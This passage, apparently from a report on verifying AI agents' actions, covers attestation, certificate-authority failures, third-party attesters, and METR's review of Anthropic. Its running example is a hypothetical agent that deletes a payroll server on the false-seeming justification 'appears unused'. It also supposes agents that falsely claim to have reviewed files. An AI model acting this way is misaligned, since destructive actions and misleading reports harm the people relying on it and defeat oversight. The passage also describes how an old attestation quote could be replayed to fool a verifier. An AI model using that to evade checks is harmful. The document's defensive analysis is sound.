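All four results were as designed, but the experiment was small. The checking program was a minimal stand-in for a real verifier, the action record was synthetic, and the "model measurement" was the hash of a label, not a measurement of an actual model. The experiment showed that the binding works on an emulator, which can't provide the security of a physical chip.

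In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (August 2026), Sokolov replaced the stand-in with Veraison, an open-source RATS verifier. He found that Veraison accepted good evidence and rejected both a swapped outcome and a signature with one altered byte, but it also accepted an old quote replayed in a new session. Veraison sent out a nonce and repeated it in its result, but its scheme for this type of chip never compared that nonce with the one inside the quote.

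An operator could exploit such a gap by recording a quote while the approved software was running, then changing the software and presenting the old quote as current. Sokolov's fix changes one line of code to make the quote's nonce available for checking and adds a policy rule that compares it with the session's nonce. With the fix, the same quote passed in its own session and failed when he replayed it. He concluded from reading the source code that Veraison's other TPM scheme had the same gap, while three schemes for other kinds of hardware did check freshness. The minimal stand-in had caught the replay that the fuller verifier missed, so a verifier can evidently conform to the architecture without performing every necessary check.

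Even a flawless verifier could not establish whether a justification is true. The chip signs whatever hash the software gives it. If the agent records "appears unused", the signed quote can establish that this exact record came with this state of the machine. By Bhardwaj and colleagues' definition, a check on the content of the justification is still self-attested, because the agent supplied it.

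In the Veraison experiment, the verifier's expected values included the hash of the outcome. That is easy to arrange in a demonstration, but nobody knows a working agent's outcome in advance. The verifier would have to calculate the expected value from each record it examined, and a match would then confirm that the record was the one the machine had committed to.

Rerunning the model may not settle the matter either, because models often choose their words partly at random, so a second run on the same input can produce a different answer. Sokolov accepts that attestation also shifts trust to the chip's maker, the verifier and whoever supplies the expected values. He leaves compromised chips and dishonest verifiers out of scope. Attestation is still useful to a regulator who fears a secretly substituted model, provided the operator has arranged for something trustworthy to measure the model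 as it loads. It would help the payroll team very little, since the audited model could have deleted their server while running on genuine hardware.

### How official the drafts are

Product pages and papers often mention IETF documents, which vary widely in standing. Anyone may post an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors update or replace it. The IETF does not endorse individual drafts. A working group may adopt a draft, which means it agrees to develop it, but only some adopted drafts become published standards. The table shows the status of these documents in mid-2026.

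| Document | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| RATS architecture | Attester, verifier and relying party | Published in 2023 for information, not as a standard |
| Entity Attestation Token | A format for evidence and results | Published in 2025 as a proposed standard |
| Two RATS drafts on attestation results | How a verifier expresses its verdict | Adopted drafts |
| SCITT architecture | Transparency logs for signed statements | Adopted draft |
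| WIMSE architecture | Identities for running software | Adopted draft |
| Agent auditing architecture | Linked records of instructions, delegation and actions | Individual draft, due to expire on 19 November 2026 |
| ANS version 2 | Names and registration for agents | Individual draft, due to expire on 15 October 2026 |
| Sokolov's draft on action records | Binding an agent's record to hardware evidence | Individual draft, due to expire on 30 December 2026 |

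Kuehlewind and Birkholz build their auditing architecture mostly from adopted or published parts, including RATS, SCITT and the OAuth system for granting permissions. Working groups have reviewed those parts, but none had adopted the proposal to combine them for auditing agents. No working group had adopted the draft by Courtney and colleagues either, although the Linux Foundation now hosts ANS separately. An operator can therefore truthfully advertise that its agent logs use IETF-standard components while still deciding for itself which events to record and who keeps a copy.

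## What do the failures of web certificate authorities show?

An operator that can't expect outsiders to believe its logs could ask an independent body to vouch for it. Websites have done this since the 1990s through certificate authorities, most of them companies, which vouch for sites to visitors who can't check for themselves. When an authority fails, browser makers usually demand a public explanation, so outsiders can trace how false attestations came about and who noticed them.

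### What a certificate authority vouches for

When a browser connects to google.com, it receives a public key, which might belong to Google or to somebody intercepting the connection. The site therefore also sends a certificate, a signed statement from an authority that the key belongs to that domain name. Before signing, the authority tests whether the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to add a particular record to DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. For some certificates the authority also checks the organisation, but an ordinary certificate doesn't establish who runs the site or whether they are honest.

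The browser accepts the signature because the authority is on a list that comes with the browser or the operating system. Each authority uses a root key to approve intermediate keys, which sign the certificates for websites. The list of roots is the browser's trust anchor. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each maintain their own list.

Any authority on the list can vouch for any site, so a small Dutch company's signature on a certificate for google.com counts for as much as that of the authority Google chose. In He and Yu's quorum, an action needs several approvals. Here one is enough, and each added authority makes the system weaker. If each of n authorities has an independent chance p of signing a false certificate for a given site in a year, then

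P(at least one false certificate) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 50 authorities each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the probability that at least one fails is about 40%. A site's owner can publish a DNS record naming the authorities it uses, but the record restrains only authorities that follow the rules and still control their own systems.

The site's owner pays the authority for a certificate, or uses a free authority such as the nonprofit Let's Encrypt. The visitor, who is the relying party, pays nothing and rarely knows which authority signed the certificate. A commercial authority therefore earns money by issuing certificates quickly and bears little of the harm from a false one, unless a browser maker removes the authority from its list of trusted ones.

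### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for government services. PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified it against a European standard for certificate authorities. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs what happened when an intruder broke in.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters DigiNotar's web servers |
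| 1 July | The intruder reaches the network that holds the certificate servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | DigiNotar detects the break-in and begins revoking the false certificates it knows about |
| 28 August | A false certificate for Google's sites, still unrevoked, appears in public |
| 30 August | DigiNotar calls in the security firm Fox-IT |

The investigators identified 531 false certificates. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 298,000 network addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The public learned of the attack 40 days after DigiNotar detected the break-in, and only because Chrome contained a short list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites. Chrome warned a user in Iran, who posted the certificate online.

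DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that a suspicious entry could still be a clue, but the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing. They also found serial numbers that matched no certificate in DigiNotar's records, so there may have been other false certificates that nobody ever saw. Because DigiNotar could no longer tell which certificates were genuine, all those from the affected servers had to be discarded. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and the company went bankrupt in September 2011, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*.

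### Making every certificate public

Engineers at Google responded to such failures with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs meant to make unlogged certificates useless. According to the project, earlier audits tended to examine an authority's practices and past performance, not whether its certificates were technically correct. The logs let outsiders examine the certificates directly.

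1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to a log.
2. The log returns a signed promise, called a signed certificate timestamp, to add the entry soon, normally within a day.
3. The authority puts promises from more than one log into the finished certificate.
4. Each log adds the entry to a Merkle tree, the structure of paired hashes from the previous section, and signs the hash at the top.
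5. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the promises. Chrome and Safari refuse a certificate that has none.
6. Programs called monitors read the logs and look for certificates that shouldn't exist.

The log gives a promise because a proof would take too long. Educated Guesswork, a technical blog, explains that the log has to collect a batch of certificates before it can build the tree. If it built one tree a day, a site would wait twelve hours on average for its certificate.

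Suppose a log holds four certificates with hashes h₁ to h₄. It combines them in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)
h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The log's operator proves that the log contains certificate 2 by supplying h₁ and h₃₄, which form an inclusion proof. The checker hashes certificate 2 to get h₂, combines it with h₁ to get h₁₂, combines that with h₃₄, and compares the result with the signed root. Doubling the number of certificates adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million certificates needs about 20 hashes per proof.

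A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. If the operator adds certificates 5 and 6 to the tree above, the new root is H(old root, h₅₆). The operator supplies h₅₆, and a monitor that kept the old root can calculate the new one. If the operator had also replaced certificate 2, the left half of the tree would have a different hash, and no value of h₅₆ would let the monitor calculate the new root from the old one.

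A dishonest log could still show one tree to the public and another to its victim. MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ* describes a design in which every browser requests both kinds of proof from the log and stores the last root it saw. But requesting proofs for every certificate would reveal to the log which sites the user visits, so in practice browsers rely mostly on the signed promises. DigiCert, itself a certificate authority, notes that requiring promises from several logs prevents an authority and a single log operator from hiding a false certificate.

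If an intruder like DigiNotar's issued certificates today, the main browsers would reject any that weren't logged, and anyone could see those that were. This rejection gives authorities a reason to log every certificate they issue. The operator logs in the previous section had no such enforcement, so an event could bypass them.

### What the logs exposed

Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities, with brands that included VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested in a public log. Symantec employees had made the certificate as a test. According to Boing Boing (2017), Symantec fired the employees responsible, and Google pressed the company into a costly audit after finding far more wrongly issued certificates than Symantec had first revealed. The total came to more than 2,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google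 To Distrust Symantec Certificates*, and Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates.

In January 2017, after the audit, an independent researcher searching the logs reported another 108 improper certificates. Some came from Crosscert, a South Korean company that Symantec had given access to its issuing system. Böck reports that several companies had such access without sufficient oversight, and that Symantec knew of some of the problems but did not disclose them.

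Together these partners had issued about 30,000 certificates. SecurityWeek reports that Symantec called Google's account of the scale "exaggerated and misleading". The figure does seem to include every certificate the partners issued, even those that may have been accurate. But a certificate is supposed to assure visitors that somebody competent checked, and Symantec could no longer give that assurance for any of them.

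Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced on 27 June that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates that autumn. Google's reasons came from the reports that authorities must publish on each of their mistakes, not from a failed audit, a break-in or a famous forged certificate. In a passage that *Chrome’s Entrust Certificate Distrust* quotes, Google describes six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Because the reports were public, anyone could compare what Entrust had promised after one mistake with what it did before the next, even if none of the mistakes was a disaster.

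### Entries that nobody read

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare acknowledges that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for it without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. An impostor who had one of these certificates and controlled a user's connection could have read which sites the user looked up. Chrome and Firefox did not trust Fina, but Windows and Microsoft's Edge browser did.

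Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to notice the certificates, because it helps run Certificate Transparency and offers log monitoring to its customers. Yet it learned of them from outsiders, through a mailing list and its vulnerability reporting programme. Microsoft requires yearly audits, so an auditor should have examined Fina at least once in those eighteen months, but the certificates came to light through the mailing list.

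Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Fina said it had been testing its systems, and that it had kept control of the secret keys and then destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. The logs showed that the certificates existed, but outsiders had to rely on Fina's own account of what it did with the keys.

Part of the difficulty is the number of alerts. In *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, Cloudflare reports that it monitors more than 650,000 customer domains and admits that the alerts had a "noise problem". Cloudflare constantly renews certificates for those customers, and every renewal appears in the logs alongside anything suspicious.

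In September 2026, attackers obtained false certificates although the certificate authorities had followed the rules. The attackers broke into the organisations that run the country domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as) and changed DNS records. This let them pass the usual test of control over google.sl and similar names. *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (Google, 2026) finds no reason to blame the authorities. A perfect audit of the authorities would not have prevented the attack.

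The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) reports twelve unauthorized certificates for Google and YouTube names, eleven issued by Let's Encrypt and one by ZeroSSL. The authorities revoked them between 34 hours and more than six days after they first appeared in a log. Every other recent certificate for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as had come from Google's own authority, so a rule that flagged any other issuer could have caught some of them at once. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* gives a larger total because the attackers had other targets too. After the attack, Google used the logs to find other victims and block those certificates.

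### Keys that anyone could guess

The most embarrassing case came a few weeks later and involved eMudhra, an Indian authority that had created eight intermediate keys in April 2025. Each secret key should have been a random 384-bit number. According to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, one was 4, and others were 56 and 115.

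For keys of this type, the public key Q is

Q = d·G

where d is the secret number and G is a fixed point on a curve that everyone knows. Calculating Q from d is quick. Working backwards from Q is practically impossible if d is a random 384-bit number, but anyone who tries 1, 2, 3 and so on will find 4 at the fourth attempt. With d, that person could sign a certificate for any site in the world.

eMudhra says the weak keys went unnoticed for eighteen months and through two independent audits. The company blamed one step in its key ceremony, the formal procedure for generating the keys. The public keys were in the certificates, so an auditor could have checked them directly instead of relying on the procedure. Trying the numbers up to 115 would have exposed all three keys that Greig lists.

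*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026) describes how a researcher known as Wayne eventually proved that he had access to the eight secret keys. He used each key to sign a short message beginning "We have a problem here". Anyone could check the signatures against eMudhra's public certificates without relying on Wayne's reputation or eMudhra's.

Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* records that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. There is no evidence that anyone misused the keys, and Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) notes that a safeguard in the major browsers would have exposed any attempt to use them against those browsers' users. Other software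 is less well protected because many programs keep their own list of authorities and never check for revocations. The weak intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040.

### The power to withdraw trust

Public logs would have changed much less if browser makers couldn't punish an authority for what the logs revealed. Website owners have little use for a certificate that sets off a warning in Chrome, so an authority that Chrome drops loses most of its business. Browser makers also answer to the people who rely on the certificates, at least to the extent that users can switch browsers.

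Browsers can stop trusting an authority without proving that it is still dangerous. After the weak keys were discovered, eMudhra said it would leave the business, which brought in only 1% of its revenue, but its remaining root was still on Chrome's list. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates under that root too, because eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the eight known keys.

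The cutoff was 16 November 2026. Chrome uses the date of the earliest promise signed by a log, not the date eMudhra wrote in the certificate, so eMudhra could not get around the cutoff by backdating certificates. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' terms, Chrome avoided a self-attested check by taking the date from a party that eMudhra did not control.

Withdrawing trust also harms website owners who did nothing wrong. eMudhra first estimated that about 30,000 certificates needed replacing, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026). Symantec had so many customers that Google phased out its certificates gradually. Chrome rejected the last of the old ones only in 2018, after Symantec had sold the business. A large authority can therefore expect gentler treatment than a small one for a comparable fault. The harm is smaller when customers can get certificates elsewhere. When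 Chrome and Mozilla dropped Entrust, it arranged to keep serving its customers through another authority, SSL.com, as Cloudflare reports.

Google is in an awkward position because it makes the most popular browser and runs an authority that competes with the ones it judges. Openness limits the scope for abuse. Mozilla questions authorities in public, and anyone can read the exchange with eMudhra in Mozilla's *Private key compromise of eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (2026). Browser makers also limit abuse by making separate decisions, but this left Edge users exposed to Fina's certificates when Chrome and Firefox users weren't.

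They can also set rules for the whole industry. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026) gives authorities until 15 March 2027 to stop using ECDSA P-256, a common type of key. After that, Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors to sites that still depend on an authority that uses these keys.

### How far the analogy holds for agents

The web's remedy depends on people who can recognize a false certificate. Google knows that it did not ask for a certificate for google.sl. There is also a clear rule that nobody may issue a certificate without permission from whoever controls the name. Unmitigated Risk, a blog on certificate security, calls intent irrelevant in the 1.1.1.1 case because Fina issued a certificate that shouldn't exist.

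Some claims about agents are similar. If a registry lists an agent under payments.example.com, the owner of example.com can tell whether the entry is genuine. If a log records that a manager approved deleting a server, the manager can deny it. Public or shared records should therefore work fairly well for identity and authorisation. But they would share the weakness of certificates. The Agent Name Service checks that an applicant controls a domain, so the attackers who took over .gh could probably have registered an agent under google.com.gh.

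False claims about facts are harder to recognise. The payroll team could recognise "appears unused" as false, but only if somebody told them about the deletion in time. The agent might also have broken no rule, because the server really had been idle for 14 days. If an agent falsely claims to have reviewed every file, the only person harmed may be the one who receives the report, and that person usually asked for the review because they hadn't read the files. Nobody can recognise a false statement of the agent's motive just by looking at it.

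The number of actions makes monitoring agents even harder. A website may need a handful of certificates a year, while an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in an afternoon, and Cloudflare struggled with noise when it was monitoring only certificates. Anthropic's classifier flagged 0.4% of ordinary requests. If a monitor wrongly flagged agents' actions at the same rate, a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have to deal with 40 false alarms daily.

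Certificates also contain little that anyone wants to hide, whereas an agent's records may include customers' details and business plans. Publishing only hashes of the records would keep this information private, but outsiders couldn't search the hashes for false justifications as monitors search the logs for false certificates.

A false certificate does harm only while somebody is using it, so revoking it after 34 hours can still protect most people. But a deleted server is gone within minutes, so even the quickest response in the September attacks would have been far too slow to help the payroll team.

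### What an operator could borrow

The requirement to log before use carries over best to AI agents. A cloud provider could refuse any destructive command from an agent unless it came with a signed receipt from a log outside the operator's control. The operator would then have a reason to log every such command, just as authorities log every certificate they want Chrome to accept. This would close the gap in operators' logs only for actions that pass through a service willing to enforce the rule. It would not cover an agent that deletes files on the operator's own machines.

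Whoever can recognise the error should hear about it before the damage is done. For the server, that means notifying the owner, at an address the agent can't edit, and waiting a few days before deleting anything. Such a delay would be intolerable for every tool call, but it does little harm before the permanent deletion of a machine that supposedly does nothing. Notifying the owner also reduces irrelevant notices, because the payroll team would hear only about its own servers.

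The web's worst design choice was to let each certificate authority vouch for every site, so a thief with any one of eMudhra's keys could have impersonated all of them. An operator can easily avoid this by limiting what each attesting source may vouch for. The test server, for example, should be able to sign test results but not licences or approvals, so that a thief who stole its key could forge only test results.

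The eMudhra case is also a reason to test what an attesting source produces, not only its procedures. An operator that relies on a security scanner could occasionally give it software with a known flaw and see whether it still signs a clean result. If it does, the operator needs to be able to stop relying on the scanner. That is much easier with a second scanner already in place, since an operator with only one would have to either halt its releases or accept results it no longer believes.

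## When can a third party vouch for an agent?

Companies, nonprofits and governments already offer to vouch for AI agents, or for the companies that build and run them, but few of these bodies look at individual actions. The operator of the cost-cutting agent might truthfully tell the payroll team that the agent has a certified identity, that auditors approved the company's procedures, and that the underlying model did well in independent tests. All of this could be true even if nobody had checked whether the payroll server was in use.

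### What each body certifies

An identity issuer establishes which organisation or person is responsible for an agent. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) names GLEIF, FIDO and iProov among those building identity and approval systems for agents. GLEIF oversees a global system of company identifiers, the FIDO Alliance writes standards for signing in without a password, and iProov sells face checks. A good approval system could establish that a particular manager agreed to delete a particular server, and therefore that the deletion was authorised, but not that the manager knew about payroll.

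Governments want identities for their own agents too. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, who said in August that federal agencies had no common system for identifying agents. Cossa wants an agent's identity to be the basis for deciding what it may do. That is sensible, but the cost-cutting agent already has permission to delete servers, and confirming its identity would not show whether its reason for deleting them is true.

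Compliance auditors examine procedures. A SOC 2 report, which many business customers ask software companies for, gives an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The more demanding version covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, cover how an organisation manages its AI systems. An auditor might pick 25 deletions and check whether each has a recorded reason and an approval. The payroll deletion could pass, because "appears unused" is a recorded reason.

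Evaluation institutes such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute measure how models behave across many tasks. Suppose an institute correctly finds that 98% of the servers an agent calls unused are unused. If the agent deletes 500 servers a year, about ten of them will have been in use. The test result applies equally to all 500 deletions, so it can't be used to identify which ones were mistakes.

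Insurers have also begun to cover agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines a standard for agents, audits against that standard, and insurance. Unlike most auditors, an insurer loses its own money if it is too lenient, so a low premium is some evidence that an agent seldom causes expensive accidents. But a policy covers only certain losses, and the payout may come long after the harm, such as a missed payday.

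| Outside body | What it can establish | What the payroll team would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Identity issuer | Which company runs the agent | Whether the server is in use |
| Compliance auditor | That the company generally followed its procedures | Whether the procedure asks about monthly jobs |
| Evaluation institute | How often the agent is right on a set of tasks | Whether this deletion is one of the errors |
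| Insurer | That it will pay for certain losses | Whether a loss is about to happen |
| Government register | That a person or company holds a licence or permission | Whether this use of the permission is right |

An outside body can vouch for part of a single justification if it holds the relevant fact. A medical board can confirm that a doctor has a licence today, and AWS can confirm how much traffic a server had. For anything else, it would have to investigate the individual case, as an inspector does after an accident. Investigating is too slow and expensive for most of what agents do, though perhaps not for the permanent deletion of a production system.

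### Why an advertised ability is cheap talk

A customer who can't check every action still has to choose an agent, and average ability matters for that choice. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) argues that today's protocols give customers very little information for making it. An agent can list contract summarisation as a skill, but the listing has no field for how often its summaries are right, who measured this, or when the measurement expires. A reliable agent and a poor one can therefore publish the same listing. The poor one may not be lying, since language models are bad at judging their own competence.

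The title refers to a 1970 paper on used cars by the economist George Akerlof. A "lemon" is a bad car that buyers can't tell from a good one, so they offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find this too low and withdraw, so the average quality drops and the price falls again.

Suppose customers would pay $2,000 a month for an agent they knew was reliable and $1,000 for one they knew was unreliable. If half of all agents are reliable and customers can't tell which from the listings, they will pay about $1,500 for any of them. Making an agent reliable costs its seller an extra $300 in computing and testing, but the seller receives $1,500 either way. Sellers therefore stop spending the $300, and the price falls towards $1,000.

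Better wording in the listing can't help. If a phrase made customers more confident, every seller would use it, because using it is free, and customers would then learn nothing from it. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that are free to make and can't be checked.

A test can separate the sellers if passing it costs a bluffer more than it costs an honest seller. Let g be what a seller gains when customers believe its agent is reliable, here $1,000. Let h be what an honest seller pays to pass the test, and c the extra cost to a bluffer. Mittal proves that honest sellers can separate themselves from bluffers if and only if

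h ≤ g and h + c > g

The first condition makes the test worthwhile for honest sellers, and the second makes faking it unprofitable. If passing costs an honest seller $200, it must cost a bluffer more than $1,000 in total. A bluffer who could pass for $900, perhaps by secretly paying people to do the test tasks, would do so. When honest sellers can pass for nothing, the rule becomes c > g, meaning that the cost of sustaining a false claim must exceed the gain from it.

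Reputation can supply some of that cost. If an overclaiming seller has a probability p of getting caught in each period, and values next period's income at a fraction d of today's, Mittal estimates the future income it risks losing at roughly

d/(1 − d) · p · g

With d at 0.9 and a 20% chance of getting caught, this comes to 1.8g, which is enough to deter overclaiming without any test. With a 5% chance, it is only 0.45g. The calculation assumes a seller keeps its identity. A seller that can buy a new domain name and register again, as the Agent Name Service would allow, loses much less.

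Mittal reports no measurements from a real market. A simulation in the paper behaves as the proofs predict, with quality collapsing when c is below g, but it used no language model and he chose all the numbers. The argument probably applies better to unknown agents in open registries than to products from large companies, whose customers can run trials, compare results and complain.

### Who checks the attester

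Customers can't each run a thorough test of every agent, so Mittal proposes that independent attesters run the tests and sign the results. He gives three replies to the objection that this only moves the problem, because a customer who doesn't know whether to trust the agent won't know whether to trust the attester either.

First, the attester should publish a test that others can re-run. It would sign a statement that it ran a named public benchmark with a given random seed, and attach the full transcript, instead of giving a general endorsement. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test, much as anyone can search public logs for false certificates.

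Second, customers should keep their own checks. They can test an agent on a few tasks whose answers they already know before trusting it with real ones. They can also compare an attester's predictions with later results. If the attester predicted 91% accuracy and only 80 of the first 100 results were right, bad luck is unlikely to be the reason. Mittal argues that a corrupt attester would then only deprive customers of a saving, since they could go back to testing agents themselves. That seems too optimistic about customers who have stopped testing because attestations were cheaper, since they may not find out that they need to start again until something goes wrong.

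Third, the attester can post a bond, a sum of money that goes to a harmed customer if a re-run shows that the result was inflated.

Mittal concedes that collusion between a seller and an attester can be profitable until customers have seen enough results to notice. A re-run can expose an invented score but not a biased choice of tests. Some tests are expensive to repeat, and for those the customer must again take the attester's word. The first reply also involves a tradeoff, because sellers can train their agents on a public benchmark, which makes bluffing easier, but outsiders can't re-run a secret one.

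### How large the bond has to be

The necessary size depends on how often anyone looks. Suppose an attester gains $1,000 by passing an agent that should have failed, and that outsiders re-run 2% of its tests. If every re-run of a false result exposes it, the attester's expected loss is 2% of the bond. Cheating stops paying when

0.02 × bond > $1,000

so the bond must exceed $50,000. In general, it must exceed the gain divided by the chance of exposure.

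The $50,000 bond is for one attestation. If the same bond covers 100 false attestations, the attester gains $100,000 and has an expected loss of only about $43,000, even though there is an 87% chance that someone re-runs at least one of them. A single bond covering all 100 would have to exceed about $115,000.

Few small attesters could set aside such sums, and more checking is often cheaper than a large bond. If outsiders re-ran 20% of the tests, the bond for one attestation would fall to $5,000. Paying forfeited bonds to customers gives them a reason to do some of this checking.

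Agents complicate the rule for forfeiting a bond because their results vary. An agent that is right 91% of the time will typically score between 85 and 97 on a test of 100 tasks. The rule has to allow a margin so that an honest attester doesn't lose the bond to an unlucky re-run, but a dishonest attester can inflate results within that margin. A test of 10,000 tasks would shrink the margin to less than one percentage point either way, but would cost about a hundred times as much to repeat.

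### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial, which they published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

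The trial covered 473 plants, of which 233 went into the treatment group. For these plants, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers went back to a random 20% of the measurements and took them again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

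Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then reduced their emissions, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully for plants in the treatment group. This suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character or skill. The trial can't show which of the changes mattered most. Its auditors also measured a quantity that a second engineer could measure again, but no one can reinspect a server after it has been deleted.

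TRUSTe is an example from technology of certification that didn't do what customers thought. It sold seals that websites could display to show they met its privacy standards, and it told the public on its own site that it rechecked certified companies every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped these rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The company agreed to pay $200,000.

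The economist Benjamin Edelman found in 2011 that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The lemons model offers an explanation. If a dishonest site can get a seal about as cheaply as an honest one, and gains more from visitors' trust, it has more reason to apply. Third-party checks have failed beyond early internet companies too. For example, eMudhra's auditors missed that its keys were guessable.

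AI companies are now setting up similar arrangements. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, the largest user of Claude Code, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pool or from governments, but no such fund exists. A central pool was one of the reforms in Gujarat, so Anthropic's preference has some experimental support. Until a pool exists, Accenture will have two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, its fees for the evaluations and its use of Claude Code.

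### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids the payment problem but has others. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

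EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR staff working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, which is far more access than outsiders usually get. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR neither asked to try the unreleased models itself nor was given the chance. Its conclusions therefore rest on Anthropic's records and on what Anthropic's employees said. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

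Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. Bot Mutiny adds that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

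Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. This is much better than a silent omission because readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to rely on METR's testimony where the evidence might have let them judge for themselves.

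Some such projects need less secrecy. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators state that the report notes every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

METR's access was most useful for comparing Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version, where it also said that this was more likely too high than too low and that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

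The public statement was true on that indicator, just as an agent's claim about an idle server can be true. A careful outsider could detect some of the company's doubt. A blogger commenting on the public version in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noticed that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low" but with less conviction. But only someone with the private version could see how close the number was.

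METR also disagreed with part of the company's conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

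Some critics think METR is too close to the company to do this job. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. During the assessment, one team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

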